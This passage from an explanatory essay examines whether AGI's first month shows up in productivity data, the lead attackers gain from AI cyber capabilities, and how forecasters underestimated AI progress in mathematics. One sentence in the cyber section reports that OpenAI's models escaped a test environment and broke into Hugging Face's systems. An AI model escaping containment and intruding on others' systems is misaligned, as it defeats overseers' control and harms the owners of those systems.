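Productivity is the better measure, since an AI that did people's work should raise their output per hour. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to The Tribune. The yearly increase had been 2.2% in the previous quarter, as first published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), and 1.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These differences are too small to mean anything.

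The quarterly rate was 3.6%, down from the 4.9% first published for the same quarter of 2025. Concluding from this drop that AGI had slowed the economy would be as silly as crediting it with the 4.3%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that productivity often swings widely from one quarter to the next.

The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists would expect a fall if machines were taking over work, but the share had been falling on and off since about 2000, so the record low may have nothing to do with September.

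If AI had raised American output by 1% every day from 3 September to the end of the third quarter, the extra output would have been worth more than $20 billion. Those 28 days were part of a 92-day quarter, so output for the whole quarter would have been 0.3% higher, adding about 1.2 percentage points to the annual rate of growth. The November revision alone added 0.9 points, so a boost of that size would be very hard to distinguish from a correction to the data.

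Much bigger effects would be obvious. If output had doubled for those 28 days, the quarter's total would have been 30% higher. The US figures rule out an increase that large.

The industrial revolution would not have shown up in a single month's economic accounts, although people living in Manchester could see the mills going up. British output grew by roughly 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, or about a sixth of a percent a month. The claim that AI could transform the world in its first month is therefore much stronger than the claim that it will be as important as steam.

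The September test also covers only the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and whether Astra meets that definition is a matter of opinion. The Hornet separates thresholds for reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience and moral behaviour, and concludes that AI has reached only the first. The AI researcher Gary Marcus says Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

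The thirty days therefore show what happened after the release of a system that was superb at mathematics but uneven at office work, and some of whose abilities OpenAI restricted. They are weak evidence about a machine that matched the best expert in every field, which could have managed the construction of its own factories, and even weaker evidence about a machine with an average adult's abilities, which would have spent the month studying. Companies had also been using models nearly as good for months before 3 September, so the August figures used for comparison already included some of those models' effects.

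### Where little has to be built

Some discoveries can go from theory to practical use without most of the usual steps, such as building a factory, getting regulatory approval and finding willing customers. For example, an attack on a computer system requires only a flaw and a program that exploits it.

AI had become very good at this by September. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building such programs. During testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the Google software that runs programs inside web pages. OpenAI gave only a small group of approved users access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Fried notes that OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

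Anthropic had faced the same problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker one, so the defenders had about two months' head start.

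Two months may not be enough time for organisations to install even a free software repair. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used that flaw to lock computers all over the world, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The worm spread in about a day, but many organisations had not installed the repair in 59 days. Software repairs depend on adoption, like vaccines and electric motors, while an attack does not. The harmful effects of an AI's first month could therefore reach ordinary people well before most of the useful ones.

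Cryptography has the same imbalance. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, works because multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233. Finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and for a 309-digit product, the size of a 1024-bit key, it takes an enormous amount of computing. Someone who discovered a fast way to factor such numbers could start breaking keys the same day.

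In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) explains that one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. The damage should be limited, because the American standards agency stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. But some systems still use them almost thirteen years later, so if AI found a comparable weakness in current keys, replacing them all could take years.

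The Riemann hypothesis is also about primes, but its proof breaks no codes. A codebreaking method that relied on the hypothesis being true would have worked before anyone proved it. Musk, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the proof's use so far is that other theorems no longer depend on an assumption. For example, Helge von Koch showed in 1901 that if the hypothesis is true, the usual formula must match the number of primes up to any limit to within a certain error. Mathematicians can now state his result without that condition, which is a change within mathematics.

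Within mathematics, AI changed people's plans very quickly. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so the share might have been higher a week later.

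Nothing had to be built for this to happen. A student who has spent three years on a problem can read that a model solved it overnight and start looking at jobs in finance the next day. The survey measured what people expected rather than what they did, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Universities tend to hire mathematicians once a year, starting in the autumn for jobs that begin the following summer or later, so few of the departures could show up in the figures before 2027.

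## What did forecasters expect, and how did they do?

Most experts have expected human-level AI to take years, not weeks, to become far better than people. But AI did original mathematics much sooner than they expected, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts for the next stage.

### From human level to far beyond it

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and got 170 responses from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to suppose that it existed and estimate the chance that, within 2 years and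 within 30 years, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

The median answers were 10% and 75%, but opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points. The most cited authors gave lower answers, 5% and 50%. People from the AGI conferences gave higher ones, 15% and 90%, and they supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so the overall medians lean towards their views.

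AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those contacted. This time the starting point was high-level machine intelligence, a more demanding standard under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". About 280 of the respondents were asked how likely AI was to be "vastly better than humans" 2 and 30 years after that point.

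| Survey | Answers | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | about 213 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 281 | 10% | 60% |

The two-year figure stayed the same, although a machine that already beats people at everything has less far to go than one that matches a typical worker. Respondents may have had a general sense of how fast takeoff would be that didn't depend much on the definitions. Small changes in wording did affect other answers. Grace and colleagues got a combined estimate of 17 years when they asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, but 34 years when they named the years and asked for probabilities.

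They also described an argument like Good's, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the user casens (2021) asked how many months after a "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). Weak AGI is a modest standard, based on tests that include school mathematics and an old video game.

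| Date | Forecasters | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42 months | 12 to 142 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 30 months | 8 to 120 months |
| October 2025 | 332 | 33 months | – |

On a related question about a superintelligent "oracle" that need only answer questions, the median forecast in October 2025 was 22 months, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from 5 to 159 months. All these figures predate the mathematical results of 2026.

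None of the surveys asked about a single month, but the Metaculus forecast comes closest. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.2% chance that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would last less than a day, and a 25% chance that it would last less than about eight months. The chance of a gap shorter than a month was between those figures. They also gave a 12% chance that the gap would last more than 50 years.

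Müller and Bostrom describe an older poll that came closer to asking how long expert research would take. The 21 respondents, who were attending a 2009 conference on AGI, gave median dates of 2030 for AI to pass a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 to pass the Turing test (being mistaken for a person in conversation) and 2045 to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The respondents therefore expected AI to take about five years to get from passing the Turing test to doing Nobel-level research.

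### Forecasts about mathematics

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%.

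A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On this question the specialists scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on the tournament's three other AI benchmarks, which makes their poor scores harder to attribute to a single unlikely event.

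Longer-range forecasts missed by more.

| Milestone | Forecast | First result that fits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems fit for a top journal | 50% by 2045 (AI Impacts survey, 2023) | May 2026 | About 19 years too late |
| A problem as hard as a Millennium problem | 50% by 2050 (same survey) | September 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (expert panel, 2025) | September 2026 | Even odds came 4 to 14 years too late |
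| AI solves a Millennium problem autonomously | Not within ten years (Daniel Litt, January 2026) | September 2026 | At least nine years too late |

The 2025 forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a regular survey of 339 experts. Bazir, who writes about AI, reports its figure for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the question's wording. The question counts AI that would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem, so human help does not disqualify the Navier–Stokes result. The middle half of the experts' answers for 2040 ranged widely, from 30% to 81%.

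Bettors also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In July 2025, bettors on the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts. That question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof alone does not settle it.

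Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls even stronger doubts. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he says that at a conference 18 months before the interview, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not possibly solve open research problems. This is one person's recollection, and his employer sells such models. Those mathematicians were wrong if they meant language models in general, but some might say they were right about scale alone, since the models that succeeded had practised on problems with checkable answers and could use tools.

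Litt's forecasts are more informative because he gave numbers and reasons. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium-difficulty olympiad problems. He gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. It was proved ten months later. Spread evenly over the decade, his 15% would give a little over 1% for those ten months. He also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously. About eight months later, OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, although staff passed ideas between them.

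Some of his reasoning proved more accurate than his predicted dates. He expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to look like André Weil's proof of the corresponding statement for curves. Alpöge and Claude did extend a proof from that simpler setting, but it was Stepanov's rather than Weil's. He also thought models were held back because, unlike people, they could not spend months getting to know a new mathematical object unless a company trained a new model. This kind of continual learning was still limited in November, but AI proved able to solve very hard problems without it.

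Litt changed his mind before the major results arrived. In March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to work without help, at a similar cost to human experts, and write papers as good as the best few of 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026, "I now expect to lose this bet." The bet capped the cost at about $100,000 a paper. The Navier–Stokes proof cost many times that, but the tokens for OpenAI's ten results in August cost far less.

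Experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the test's problems change over time.

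### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also expected too much of technology, including AI. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, 17% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence in about 20 years.

The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated the speed of AI progress also overestimated how quickly green technology would advance. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they did, and specialists expected 60 times as much.

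Forecasters have also often expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. American unemployment was 4.2% sixteen months later, so the rise did not come at the early end of his timeline, but the late end is more than three years away.

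TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026. He might say the second forecast came true, since he declared superintelligence "undeniable" in November, and nobody can disprove that without an agreed definition of AGI.

In one forecasting survey for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The revenue result shows that forecasters don't always overestimate AI's economic effects.

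### How much the record can show

Forecasts with distant dates can make forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do, because underestimates can be exposed sooner than overestimates. If an expert expects something by 2040, the mistake is clear as soon as it happens in 2026, but if progress is slower than expected, nobody can be sure until 2040. For example, the expert panel's Millennium forecast already looks too slow, but its median forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 could still prove far too high. The 2022 tournament is less affected, because many of its questions were about a fixed year.

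Forecasters' accuracy on one subject may also be a poor guide to their accuracy on another. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found no significant difference in accuracy about 2025 between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. A forecaster who was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis may therefore still be right that a new theory of gravity will take decades to test.

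No one can yet check forecasts of how long it will take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, because forecasters don't agree that human-level AI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also find that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

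### Where forecasters stand now

The expert panel still expects AGI to take decades. A survey in April and May 2026 asked when most panel members would agree that a commercial system outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts, if it happens this century, and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did.

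The panel may still be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

Individual forecasters mostly give earlier dates. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once AI has that ability, he gives a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. He bases the second forecast partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were useful.

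Demis Hassabis has moved his date for AGI closer several times. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He admits that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sided with the longer estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

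Shane Legg's forecast had been steadier. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and called it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* reports that he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65% in late November, after the Riemann proof.

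Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories, and in December 2025 he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He therefore allowed years for a step that takes weeks in the classic argument. But models that he did not yet count as even minimal AGI were already proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove.
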